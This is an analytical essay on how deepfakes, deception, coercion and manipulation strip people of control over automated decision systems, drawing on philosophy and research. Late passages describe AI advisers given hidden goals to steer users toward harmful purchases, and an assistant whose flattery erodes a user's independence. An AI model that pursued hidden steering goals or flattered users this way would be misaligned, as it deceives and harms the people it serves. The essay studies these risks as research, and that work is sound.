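# Manipulation, deepfakes and coercion as threats to human control over automated decision systems

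## Automated decision systems and the people who control them

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions. Companies use these systems to pay invoices, hospitals use them to read scans, and armed forces use them to warn of missile attacks. Nearly all of them have a person in control, who instructs the system, approves its proposals, supervises it or can stop it. This includes ordinary users who rely on the output. These people can be influenced without any change to the software. A criminal can imitate their employer's voice, a false report can convince them there is an emergency, and a threat can make them approve something they would otherwise refuse. The system then runs as designed, but for the wrong person or on false information. How manipulation, deepfakes and coercion do this depends on what the system does and how much control people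 really have over it.

### What the systems do

A company's payment system matches invoices to orders, estimates how likely each is to be fraudulent, and sends the money once a finance employee approves. A hospital's image-reading tool marks possible tumours on a scan, and a radiologist decides what they are. An AI assistant reads its user's email, compares flights and books one with the user's card, sometimes without asking again.

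The boundary of what counts as an automated decision system is a little fuzzy. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, offers a usable test: software counts if it assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought. That includes software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction or summarises a client's file for the officer who will decide. It excludes spam filters and programs that apply a minimum age fixed by regulation. The software need not use AI, since hand-written rules can replace judgment too. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act covers a narrower class, machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

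Canada's rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021) go further in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubting that the distinction between full and partial automation matters morally. They point out that software that only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may deserve more attention than software that translates foreign company news for a financial paper without human involvement.

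### Ways of being in control

Setting goals is the most distant form of control, and a single choice can govern thousands of later decisions. For example, a finance director decides which invoices the system may pay without review, a hospital chooses how suspicious a spot must look before the tool marks it, and a traveller tells an assistant to find the cheapest flight that lands before noon.

People also control a system through the information they supply, as when a clerk enters a supplier's bank details or a user gives an assistant access to their inbox. This control is always partial, because a system may also collect data itself. The AI Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system. Directly acquired data matters a good deal for an assistant that opens web pages and messages its user has never seen.

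Most people picture a "human in the loop" as someone who approves single decisions, such as an employee who clicks to release a payment or a radiologist who confirms a tumour. A supervisor instead lets the system run, watches it, and steps in when something looks wrong. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. All of this presupposes that supervisors can tell when to step in, so a stop button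 is of little use to one who has a false picture of what is happening.

People who only rely on a system's output have the weakest form of control over it. A surgeon who reads a radiology report produced with an automated tool had no part in configuring the tool and may not know that the hospital uses one. The surgeon can still choose whether to act on the report.

In a company or a hospital, different people usually hold these kinds of control, so another may still catch a deception that fools one of them. The user of an AI assistant tends to hold them all, so if someone deceives that user, there is no one else to catch it.

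### Ideal delegation

Loi and Spielkamp describe what it would take for people to keep control after handing over so much. They treat automation as delegation from a human agent to an artificial one. Some delegated tasks are cognitive, such as judging whether an invoice is genuine, and others are executive, such as sending the money. The delegation is ideal if and only if all these tasks contribute adequately to the person's goal, as the person intended.

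In the ideal case, people control their own actions directly and the system's actions indirectly. A finance director, for example, sets the system's overarching goal rather than picking each payment. That goal settles the most important limits on what the system may do, and the director has a reasonable guarantee that the system's actions merely carry out the director's will. The person must also be fully aware that handing over cognitive work affects their own beliefs and potentially their values. A radiologist who sees the tool's marks first will search the scan differently afterwards, and ideally knows this and allows for it. Someone who meets these conditions keeps full moral and causal responsibility for what the system does.

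Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that real cases rarely match this ideal, because organisations spread responsibility, outsiders impose their own goals, and users do not understand what they are using. The ideal still helps show where an attack on the person would take effect. Suppose a criminal convinces the finance director that a new bank account belongs to a regular supplier. The system pays into that account promptly and accurately. By Loi and Spielkamp's definition, the delegation has failed because the payment does not serve the director's goal. Yet an engineer inspecting the software would find no fault, and making it more reliable would only make the payment to the criminal more certain.

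### The human rubber stamp

A person can also take part in a decision and have almost no control over it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for a decision system that is completely automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the results. Border searches are the clearest case Wagner examines. Software combines the data attached to each airline booking, called a passenger name record, with material such as social media posts to calculate how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals. Police officers then search the passengers with high scores.

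Wagner argues that the officer, who formally decides on every search, in practice does what the software suggests. According to Frontex, the EU's border agency, EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. The police also use each search to check whether the software is picking out the right people, which is a reason to follow even a lead that looks mistaken. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but Wagner found no framework for holding the developers to account.

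The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. The 12-second figure is for the ordinary check on a traveller, and Wagner infers that officers get little longer for the software's leads. The claim that officers hardly ever ignore a lead is based on conversations with people who know the field. Officers also choose the probability above which they will investigate, which gives them real control over the goal but not over the individual passenger. The legal point still holds, because the EU's data protection law has special safeguards for fully automated decisions, and a company may escape them by having a person click "approve".

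Wagner proposes seven signs for judging whether a person makes a decision or only rubber-stamps it. They are how much time the person has, how well qualified they are, how much liability they bear when the system fails, what support they get, whether the system serves them or they must adapt to it, whether they can see all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the outcome and regularly use it. How often a reviewer changes outcomes is ambiguous on its own, because one who agrees with the system 99 times in 100 may be approving without checking, or may be carefully checking a very accurate system. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches would distinguish the two cases.

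If the finance clerk rubber-stamps the software's decisions, a fraudster only has to fool the software to get a false invoice approved.

### Trusting too much and too little

Even reviewers with enough time and full authority may accept an automated system's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. In one randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them erroneous. Participants were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The size of the effect may not carry over from labelling data to approving a transfer of millions,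 but designers of approval screens still have reason to worry that a little extra effort can change how reviewers behave.

Long use of automated systems may also weaken people's ability to check them. Bengio and colleagues report a study of clinicians whose detection of tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of working with it, though this is only one study. Loss of skill is a different problem from automation bias, but the two compound each other because a reviewer who is out of practice has more reason to defer to the system.

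The opposite error is to reject a reliable system, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct mark or a clerk overrides a correct fraud alert. General suspicion is therefore a poor cure for automation bias. Suppose a yes-or-no tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts every answer lets 5 errors through. A reviewer who reverses 10 answers at random will, on average, make 9.5 right answers wrong and correct 0.5 wrong ones, leaving 14 errors. Overriding helps only when the reviewer has some evidence about which answers are wrong, and a deceiver tries to corrupt that evidence.

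### Deepfakes and disinformation

A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. A *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on the British government's website traces the word to a Reddit user who in 2017 began posting pornographic videos in which celebrities' faces replaced the performers'. The paper distinguishes swapping one face for another, changing how a real person's face moves, generating the face of someone who does not exist, and synthesising a voice.

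Disinformation is false information, in any medium, that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. "Fake news" is the popular name for disinformation presented as news. Disinformation does not require AI; in one of the 2019 paper's examples, somebody slowed down footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk. Not every deepfake is disinformation, since film studios use the same methods to recreate dead actors, but deepfakes are well suited to it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes how an attacker can clone a newsreader's voice from published broadcasts, have the clone read an invented story, and lay the audio over genuine news footage. In early 2025, far-right social media channels used a clone of the journalist Georgina Findlay's voice to spread disinformation.

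In 2019, making a convincing fake still took specialist skills and professional software. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who researches deepfakes, reports that a few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing voice clone and that consumer tools can turn a described idea into polished video within minutes. Lyu expects the next fakes to respond live, including entirely synthetic participants in video calls.

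Cloning a voice costs little or nothing. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried six voice-cloning services in 2025. Four made a clone for free, one charged $5 and the other $1, NBC Miami reported. A slightly different four asked only for a ticked box as proof of permission, according to Arshad (2026) in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. Speechify, one of the free services, has since become more expensive. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) against the company lists voice cloning under a plan advertised at $19 a month, for which the user uploads a clip of 5 to 60 seconds.

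Cheap voice clones are good enough for many purposes. *The Voiceprint Fallacy (2026)* describes an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker in about 80% of trials. The same listeners recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most fraud still seems to be carried out without AI. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of the scams that people reported involved AI or a deepfake, though victims do not always know whether AI was used.

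### Where false content can enter

False content can reach an automated decision, or the person in control of it, at five points:

- The instruction. A finance clerk takes a call in the chief executive's voice, and enters the transfer it demands into the payment system.
- The data. Someone alters a scan before the hospital's tool processes it, or plants false text on a web page that an AI assistant will open.
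- The warning. A forged security alert persuades a supervisor to shut down a payment system that was working properly.
- The advice. An assistant that has taken in fake reviews recommends a fraudulent seller, and its user pays.
- The person's trust in the system. An invented news story about missed cancers leads a radiologist to ignore marks that are correct. Faked test results could do the reverse, and win a bad tool more faith than it deserves.

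## What makes control involuntary or diminished

Suppose three finance clerks each send money to the wrong account. One believed a cloned voice, one gave in to a threat, and one mistyped a digit. All three made the transfer themselves and had the authority to refuse it. Whether they were in control depends on why they acted, and philosophers who discuss that question often start from Aristotle.

### Force, ignorance and the captain in the storm

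In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as involuntary if it happens by force or through ignorance. An act is forced only if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind or captors carry somebody away. A thief who pushes a clerk's finger onto a fingerprint reader to make a payment uses force in this sense, but a thief who frightens the clerk into making the payment does not.

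For Aristotle, ignorance excuses an act only if it concerns the particular circumstances: what the person is doing, to whom, with what instrument, to what end and in what manner. One example is a man who set off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Not knowing right from wrong is no excuse. People who regret the act when they learn the truth did it involuntarily, while those who do not mind acted merely "not voluntarily".

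Threats usually produce what Aristotle calls a mixed act. One of his examples is a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm to save the crew. No one throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, but any sensible person would in a storm. Aristotle places mixed acts closer to voluntary ones because the captain chooses to act and moves his own arms, and because we have to judge an act by the circumstances in which the person chose it. In another example, a tyrant holds a person's parents and children hostage and orders that person to do something shameful. Aristotle says we may praise people who endure something base for a great good, and pardon those who give in to pressure that no human being could withstand. But he thinks there are a few acts, such as killing one's mother, that no threat can force anyone to commit.

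### Control and knowledge in the use of AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) applies two conditions derived from Aristotle to people who use AI. Users must have enough control over what happens and must know what they are doing.

An automated system can act too fast for the person supervising it to meet the control condition. An anti-missile system may have to fire before a human could decide, and trading software places orders faster than anyone can follow, so a supervisor may be on duty and still have no time to intervene.

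The knowledge condition fails less obviously. Aristotle's list of circumstances includes the instrument, which Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers often ignore. A judge may base a decision on a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, without knowing how the program arrived at it. The pilot of a Boeing 737 Max may not know why an automatic system keeps pushing the plane's nose down. Coeckelbergh's standard is that users should understand enough to give the people affected the reasons they want and need to know. A judge who relies on a risk estimate, for example, should be able to tell the defendant why it was high. Complete understanding would be too much to ask, since few people could explain every part of a lift they ride in.

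Nobody is lying to the judge or the pilot, and both still pursue their own purposes. Their control is diminished because they are less able to understand, assess or stop what the system does. Control is involuntary when a person operates the system under force, or in ignorance caused by someone else, so that it serves another's purpose. Force here includes threats, which makes this definition wider than Aristotle's.

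Coeckelbergh also points out that Aristotle's list leaves out the people *with whom* one acts. He is referring to the many engineers and data suppliers behind an AI product, but the point also applies to a clerk who does not know whose instruction they are carrying out.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, and many governments and scholars accepted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based one on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is truly their own. Coercive threats, phobias and addictions make the process fail the first requirement, and brainwashing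 and other psychological manipulation make it fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions, both of which an automated system must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

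They count the human operators as part of the system, so the same test applies to a payment system together with its clerk. The system and clerk may pay the right suppliers for years, but if they would also have paid an impostor who sounded like the chief executive, they were tracking the voice rather than the chief executive's wishes.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails here because no single person meets both parts, and an organisation cannot fix this by simply naming somebody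 as responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that the person who meets the condition needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible to act.

The tracing condition has a gap, because a deceived person can still meet it. A clerk who thoroughly understands the payment software and accepts full responsibility for using it formally meets the condition, even with no idea that the caller is a criminal. The tracking condition fails in this case because the payment follows the clerk's false beliefs rather than the facts.

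A system can also track a person's immediate reasons but not their wider ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that answers a research leader's messages and arranges meetings. Each refusal of a meeting has a decent reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to supervising students and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal would have revealed it. The leader's control is diminished even though nobody has interfered. Similarly, when a clerk is tricked, the system carries out the clerk's immediate intention to pay a particular account but defeats the wider intention to pay what the company owes.

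### Accepting a system on someone else's terms

Loi and Spielkamp describe an ideal of delegation that few users reach. They also describe two ways people rely on a system without meaningful control over it.

Control can be diminished by externally induced acceptance, in which somebody else has given the system goals that conflict with the user's. A woman joins a social network because all her friends use it and she wants company. Its designers have optimised it for her screen time, which leaves her less time to go out with her friends, though she would find that more rewarding. Like Aristotle's captain, she accepts something unwelcome because the alternative, leaving the network, is worse. Nobody has threatened her, however, and she still gets some of the company she wanted, so her control is diminished rather than involuntary. Loi and Spielkamp note that an employer who makes staff use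 a system also induces acceptance.

The other is acceptance through ignorance, and their example is a man on a dating app whose idea of the perfect partner is so misguided that he is unlikely ever to find one. He signs a consent form for a randomised experiment without understanding it and is assigned to the control group, which gets the matches the app rates worst. He then finds a partner for the first time in his life, because she is nothing like what he asked for.

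Loi and Spielkamp still deny that he had meaningful control, since he would have turned the match down if he had known how the app chose it. A good result therefore does not prove control. Aristotle would presumably say that the man acted "not voluntarily" rather than involuntarily, because he has nothing to regret. Whether his control counts as involuntary under the definition depends largely on whether the company wanted him to misunderstand the form. If it did, it induced his ignorance for its own purpose, and his control was involuntary. If he simply failed to read a clear form, his control was only diminished. Loi and Spielkamp put automation bias under the same heading, because it leads people to use a system when they would not if they knew about the bias.

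### How one person can press the button and another control the result

These accounts support an argument about deception and threats:

1. A person controls an automated decision only if the result follows that person's own reasons.
2. A threatener replaces those reasons, and a deceiver replaces the facts on which they rest.
3. The result then follows the reasons of the threatener or the deceiver.
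4. So a person may press the button while somebody else controls the result.

The first premise is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. Their tracking condition requires a system to follow the reasons of relevant human beings, but does not specify whose, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. By the same reasoning, a fraudster who understands a company's payment system and gets it to do what they want might also have it under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the fraudster is not a relevant person, because control partly depends on having a recognised place in a structure of duties. That reply settles who *ought* to control the system, but the clerk has lost control whether or not the fraudster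 counts as a relevant person.

It is also unclear what counts as a person's "own reasons". Veluwenkamp (2022) separates motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Similarly, a clerk who believes a cloned voice has a motivating reason to pay, and the system follows it perfectly. Veluwenkamp argues that motivating reasons cannot be the ones that matter for control, since even people under hypnosis act on beliefs and desires. By that standard, the clerk would be in full control. Manipulation makes beliefs and desires unreliable, so the person no longer responds to normative reasons. The clerk has no normative reason to pay, because the company owes nothing.

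Veluwenkamp acknowledges a difficulty with this reading. According to classical utilitarianism and some other moral theories, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone, so no set of facts is specifically the clerk's. Baum and colleagues answer that people have particular reasons because of their roles. The research leader has a special reason to make time for certain students because she supervises them, and the clerk has a reason to pay certain suppliers because that is the clerk's job.

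The second premise fits deception better than threats. A clerk who pays to protect a child is acting on an excellent reason of their own, as is the captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. But nobody planned the loss of the cargo, whereas the threatener chose the payment and then arranged the danger so that the clerk's love for the child would lead them to pay. The payment no longer depends on the questions that should have decided it, such as whether the invoice is genuine. Aristotle could treat the captain and the tyrant's victim alike because he was asking whether they acted voluntarily, but they differ in who controls the result.

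*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into two dimensions, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that people can act on those beliefs, values and reasons and have meaningful options. Deception damages a clerk's authenticity. A threatened clerk loses agency, because they still know the truth and hold the same values but no longer have meaningful options.

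The third premise can be checked with the tracking test. The money would have gone to whichever account the criminal named, even if the real supplier had changed banks that morning. The result depends on the criminal's wishes and not on anything that ought to matter to the clerk. Some lies fail this test, either because the clerk would have paid anyway or because the liar neither foresaw nor wanted the outcome. The conclusion is therefore only that somebody else *may* control the result.

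### Objections

A clerk who has been deceived or threatened can still cancel a payment, but that ability alone does not put the clerk in control. Fischer and Ravizza call the ability to act or not to act "regulative control". *Control Over Believing and Doxastic Responsibility* explains that they believe people can be responsible without it, but this does not mean that regulative control is enough by itself. People don't cancel payments without a reason, and the deceiver has hidden the reason from the clerk. The deceived clerk also lacks what *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* defines as "negative control", which people have if no one else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily and decide what they will aim at. A criminal who can reliably imitate the chief executive has that capacity over a clerk who always obeys the chief executive.

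The objection does show that some control remains. While the button works, a colleague can still stop the transfer, as can a clerk who begins to doubt it. The threatened clerk even knows why it should be stopped and could refuse, though with terrible consequences.

Everyone acts on some false beliefs without losing control, because most of them have no bearing on the decision. A clerk who is wrong about the chief executive's age can still pay the right supplier. Aristotle held that ignorance makes an act involuntary especially when it concerns the most important points, which he took to be the circumstances of the act and its end. Control passes to someone else only if that person also planted the belief and it steered the result.

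Exaggerated advertisements and selective news fall between outright lies and innocent errors. For such cases, Prunkl cites the philosopher John Christman's test of whether the person would, on critical reflection, feel alienated from the decision. A clerk will disown a payment at once on discovering that the chief executive's voice was fake, but may well stand by an order after discovering that the supplier's brochure was too flattering. The test gives no clear answer when the person's reasons were evenly balanced, and Kozlovski points out that reasons do not always favour a single option. If two suppliers are equally suitable, a small falsehood can decide between them, but a clerk who would have been content with either has lost little.

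Finally, some ignorance is the person's own fault. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), gives the example of a man at a fitness centre who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks an arm. Perhaps he had thrown away the instruction booklet, or not bothered to read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers call these "benighting acts", because they leave people ignorant of what they later do. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish careless ignorance, and that they doubled the penalties for drunk offenders because they could have stayed sober.

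A clerk who skips the rule to ring suppliers back on a known number is in much the same position. The carelessness affects whether others may blame the clerk, but the money still goes where the criminal wanted. The clerk controlled the decision not to ring but had lost control by the time they approved the payment. Philosophers disagree about how much blame carries over from the skipped call to the payment. Some think it carries over only if the clerk knew at the time that skipping the call was wrong.

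### Four cases

A clerk takes a call in the chief executive's cloned voice and approves a transfer to a new account. To get the money, a criminal has made the clerk believe that the transfer is company business, so the clerk's control over it is involuntary. The act is also involuntary by Aristotle's standard, since the clerk did not know who would receive the money and will regret sending it.

Another clerk knows that the transfer is fraudulent but approves it because the caller has threatened to hurt the clerk's child. Aristotle would call the act mixed, but closer to voluntary. The clerk's control over the payment system is still involuntary, because the clerk operates it under threat and for the criminal's purpose. These judgments are compatible because the clerk chose, for a good reason, to let someone else decide where the money went. A weaker threat might not make the control involuntary.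 If the caller had only threatened to spread an embarrassing rumour, the clerk would probably have had an acceptable alternative, and approving the transfer would have been a bad decision that the clerk controlled.

A hospital doctor supervises a tool that sorts scans and files the ones it judges clear without further review. Someone has circulated faked test results that make the tool look almost perfect, so the doctor now rechecks five of the filed scans a week instead of fifty. The doctor's control is diminished, because the doctor is worse placed to judge when to step in. It is still voluntary, because the doctor is still trying to find tumours and nobody has chosen which ones the hospital will miss. Control would be involuntary if a forger sent the doctor a false alarm to get the tool shut down, because the shutdown would be the forger's aim.

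The last clerk copies an account number from a genuine invoice, swaps two digits and pays a stranger. Aristotle would treat this like the catapult case and call it involuntary if the clerk regrets it. By the first premise of the argument, the clerk did not control this result, because it served none of the clerk's reasons. But no one else controlled it, and the clerk had the time, information and authority to get it right, so the clerk's control over the system was neither involuntary nor diminished. If the clerk had made the slip at the end of a twelve-hour shift, with ten seconds for each invoice, the employer's schedule would have diminished the clerk's control.

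## How manipulation differs from deception and coercion

A lie or a threat is usually easy to recognise once the facts come out. Manipulation is harder to recognise because a manipulator may neither lie nor threaten. For example, a company that sells payment software could steer a finance clerk with accurate messages, convenient settings and praise. Whether the clerk is still in control depends on how the influence works, and judging that requires some definitions.

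### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Someone can influence a person by changing the person's options or by changing how the person understands them, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum observe in *Online Manipulation* (2019). Their example is a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late. The manager might argue that customers shop later in summer, so longer hours will bring in more commission. If that fails, the manager can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the manager openly gives the staff reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject.

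If the manager instead threatens to sack anyone who goes home on time, persuasion may turn into coercion. Coercion means getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Whether a threat is coercive depends on the person's circumstances, since an employee with another job offer could ignore it. Coerced people still understand their situation and make the decision themselves. Coercion requires that understanding, because a person who did not grasp the threat would have no reason to comply.

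Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who dissuades another person from taking a flight by mentioning recent plane crashes. The crashes happened, but the listener may believe that the flight is much more dangerous than it is. A speaker who sincerely shared that fear would be mistaken but would not be deceiving the listener.

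### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. Some of these weaknesses are nearly universal, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, while others are personal. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied using this to target advertisements but did not deny that it could.

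Susser and colleagues suggest that coerced people feel used, while manipulated people feel played. A clerk who paid under threat can explain exactly why, but a clerk who was manipulated into paying cannot, because part of the reason is something the clerk never noticed.

Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief influences someone covertly. This fits awkwardly with the part of their definition that says manipulation exploits weaknesses. A clerk who hears a flawless imitation of the chief executive may reason well from a false belief. The definition covers this clerk only if relying on a familiar voice counts as a weakness, and people could hardly work together without doing so. Teaching clerks about their biases might protect them from manipulative sales techniques but would do little against a perfect fake.

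### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Susser and colleagues mostly have human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues ask what would count as manipulation by an AI system whose designers did not intend it. They discuss four features that a definition might include and find problems with all of them.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Suppose a video service rewards its recommendation system for every minute people watch. The system could then get more reward by making users' tastes easier to predict. Researchers can represent this in a diagram of causes and effects, where the system has an incentive to change users' preferences if a path runs from its action through those preferences to its reward. The system may still never learn to change them, and a system with no such incentive could behave manipulatively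 by chance.

*Intent* would separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues use the word for behaviour that makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how to reach an objective, without claiming that the system has a mind. One sign would be a system that changed its methods when they stopped working, to keep its influence over a person. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and much of the evidence lies inside models that are difficult to interpret.

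Carroll and colleagues consider covertness the feature most likely to be essential to manipulation, but they cannot say exactly what a person must be unaware of. Hardly anyone knows how recommendation systems work, but that alone doesn't make every recommendation manipulative. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable, because being asked makes them more likely to say yes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a more careful method. The experimenters secretly made a random fifth of the products in a shopping task "sponsored", and later checked participants' guesses about which products the system had promoted. They also told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again. If someone then changes their choice, the influence probably depended on being hidden.

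*Harm* is hard to define without taking a side, though it seems an obvious requirement for manipulation. One proposal is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. For a news recommender, "without it" could mean random articles, a competitor's recommendations or no recommendations at all, and each comparison could give a different answer. Some hidden influences also look beneficial. For example, more people register as organ donors when the form enrols them by default, largely because changing a default takes effort. But if the definition drops harm and covers all intentional influence, it would include a mathematics program that builds pupils' confidence.

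A person can lose control without being harmed, like the man who found a partner through a dating experiment he had not understood. Covertness therefore matters more than harm for questions of control. Intent also matters because it helps show whether the result serves someone else's purpose or no one's.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

If a manager tells a clerk, in front of the whole office, that holding up a payment is letting everyone down, many people would call this manipulation, even though the manager hides nothing. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure too weak to count as coercion, and an open guilt trip can meet either definition.

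Susser and colleagues reply that people who do this have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. Once the clerk recognises the guilt trip, it becomes one more consideration. They make a similar argument about friends who parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. The friends have coerced the drinker if the temptation is irresistible, and otherwise have merely persuaded the drinker with bad reasons.

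The reply holds only if people stop being affected by an influence once they recognise it, and often they don't. The ride-hailing company Uber has told drivers who were about to stop work that they were only $10 away from earning $330. This message exploits people's preoccupation with targets, and it can still affect a driver who knows about that tendency. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. But a driver who sees through the message, resents it and keeps driving anyway fits neither description, because the message gives little reason to continue and going home was an acceptable option.

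So the objection is right that some influence is open, irrational and not coercive. It is clearer to call this *pressure* and reserve "manipulation" for hidden influence, because a person who knows about pressure can do something about it. The clerk can ask a colleague for a second opinion or leave the payment until the next morning, but would have no reason to do either if the influence were hidden.

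### Four hard cases

A software vendor earns a fee on every automatic payment. At 5.25 each afternoon, its program accurately warns the clerk that several invoices will soon incur late charges. If the bank stops processing payments at 5.30, the timing is useful and the alert is ordinary persuasion. If the vendor chose that time because tired clerks approve more payments, the alert is manipulation. If the vendor wants the clerk to believe that late charges are much more common than they are, the alert is deception, even though it is true. Because the wording could be identical in all three cases, an investigator would have to find out why the vendor chose the time and which other alerts the program held back.

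**A default setting that favours the vendor.** The same program arrives with automatic approval switched on for every invoice under £5,000. This resembles a "nudge", the economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for arranging choices to influence the outcome. Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. They see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, perhaps justifiably. By this test, the default is not manipulative if the program displays it during installation, along with the fee. It probably is manipulative if the vendor hides it in a menu, because it then relies on people leaving settings alone. If the vendor labels the default "recommended for your business" without believing it, the vendor is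 also deceiving the customer. None of these versions is coercion, since the clerk can switch the default off.

A finance director asks an AI assistant about every large decision and always receives praise. After a year, the director has stopped consulting colleagues. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that this kind of harm comes from the course of a relationship rather than any single reply, since each reply may be warm and appropriate. Such an assistant can emerge without anyone planning it, because developers often train models to give answers that human raters approve of, and raters may approve of flattery. In that case nobody has manipulated the director, who has less control but still acts voluntarily. If the developer found that flattery kept customers paying and deliberately increased it without telling them, that would be manipulation.

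A clerk hears what sounds like their child crying, and a caller demands a transfer from the company's account. The child is safe at school. The caller lies about the danger but is open about wanting the money and about what will happen if the clerk refuses. It seems more accurate to say that the caller both deceives and coerces than that the caller only deceives, because the clerk faces the same choice, as far as they can tell, as someone whose child is in danger, and has just as good an excuse for paying. Susser and colleagues' view suggests that this is not coercion, since they hold that whether an alternative is acceptable does not depend only on what the person believes, and the clerk could have hung up without consequence. The deception also matters in practice, because a phone call to the school would defeat a fake threat but not a real one.

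### AI advisers with hidden goals

Experiments give some idea of how easily AI advice can steer people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people talk to advisers built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and half considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each of three scenarios about an imaginary user, participants rated four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option suited the user and three were harmful. For the purchases, the harmful options were a probable scam, a product over budget, and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees.

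The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help the participant. The second was manipulative, and was instructed that it would earn 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same hidden goal, plus a list of eleven manipulation strategies drawn from psychology.

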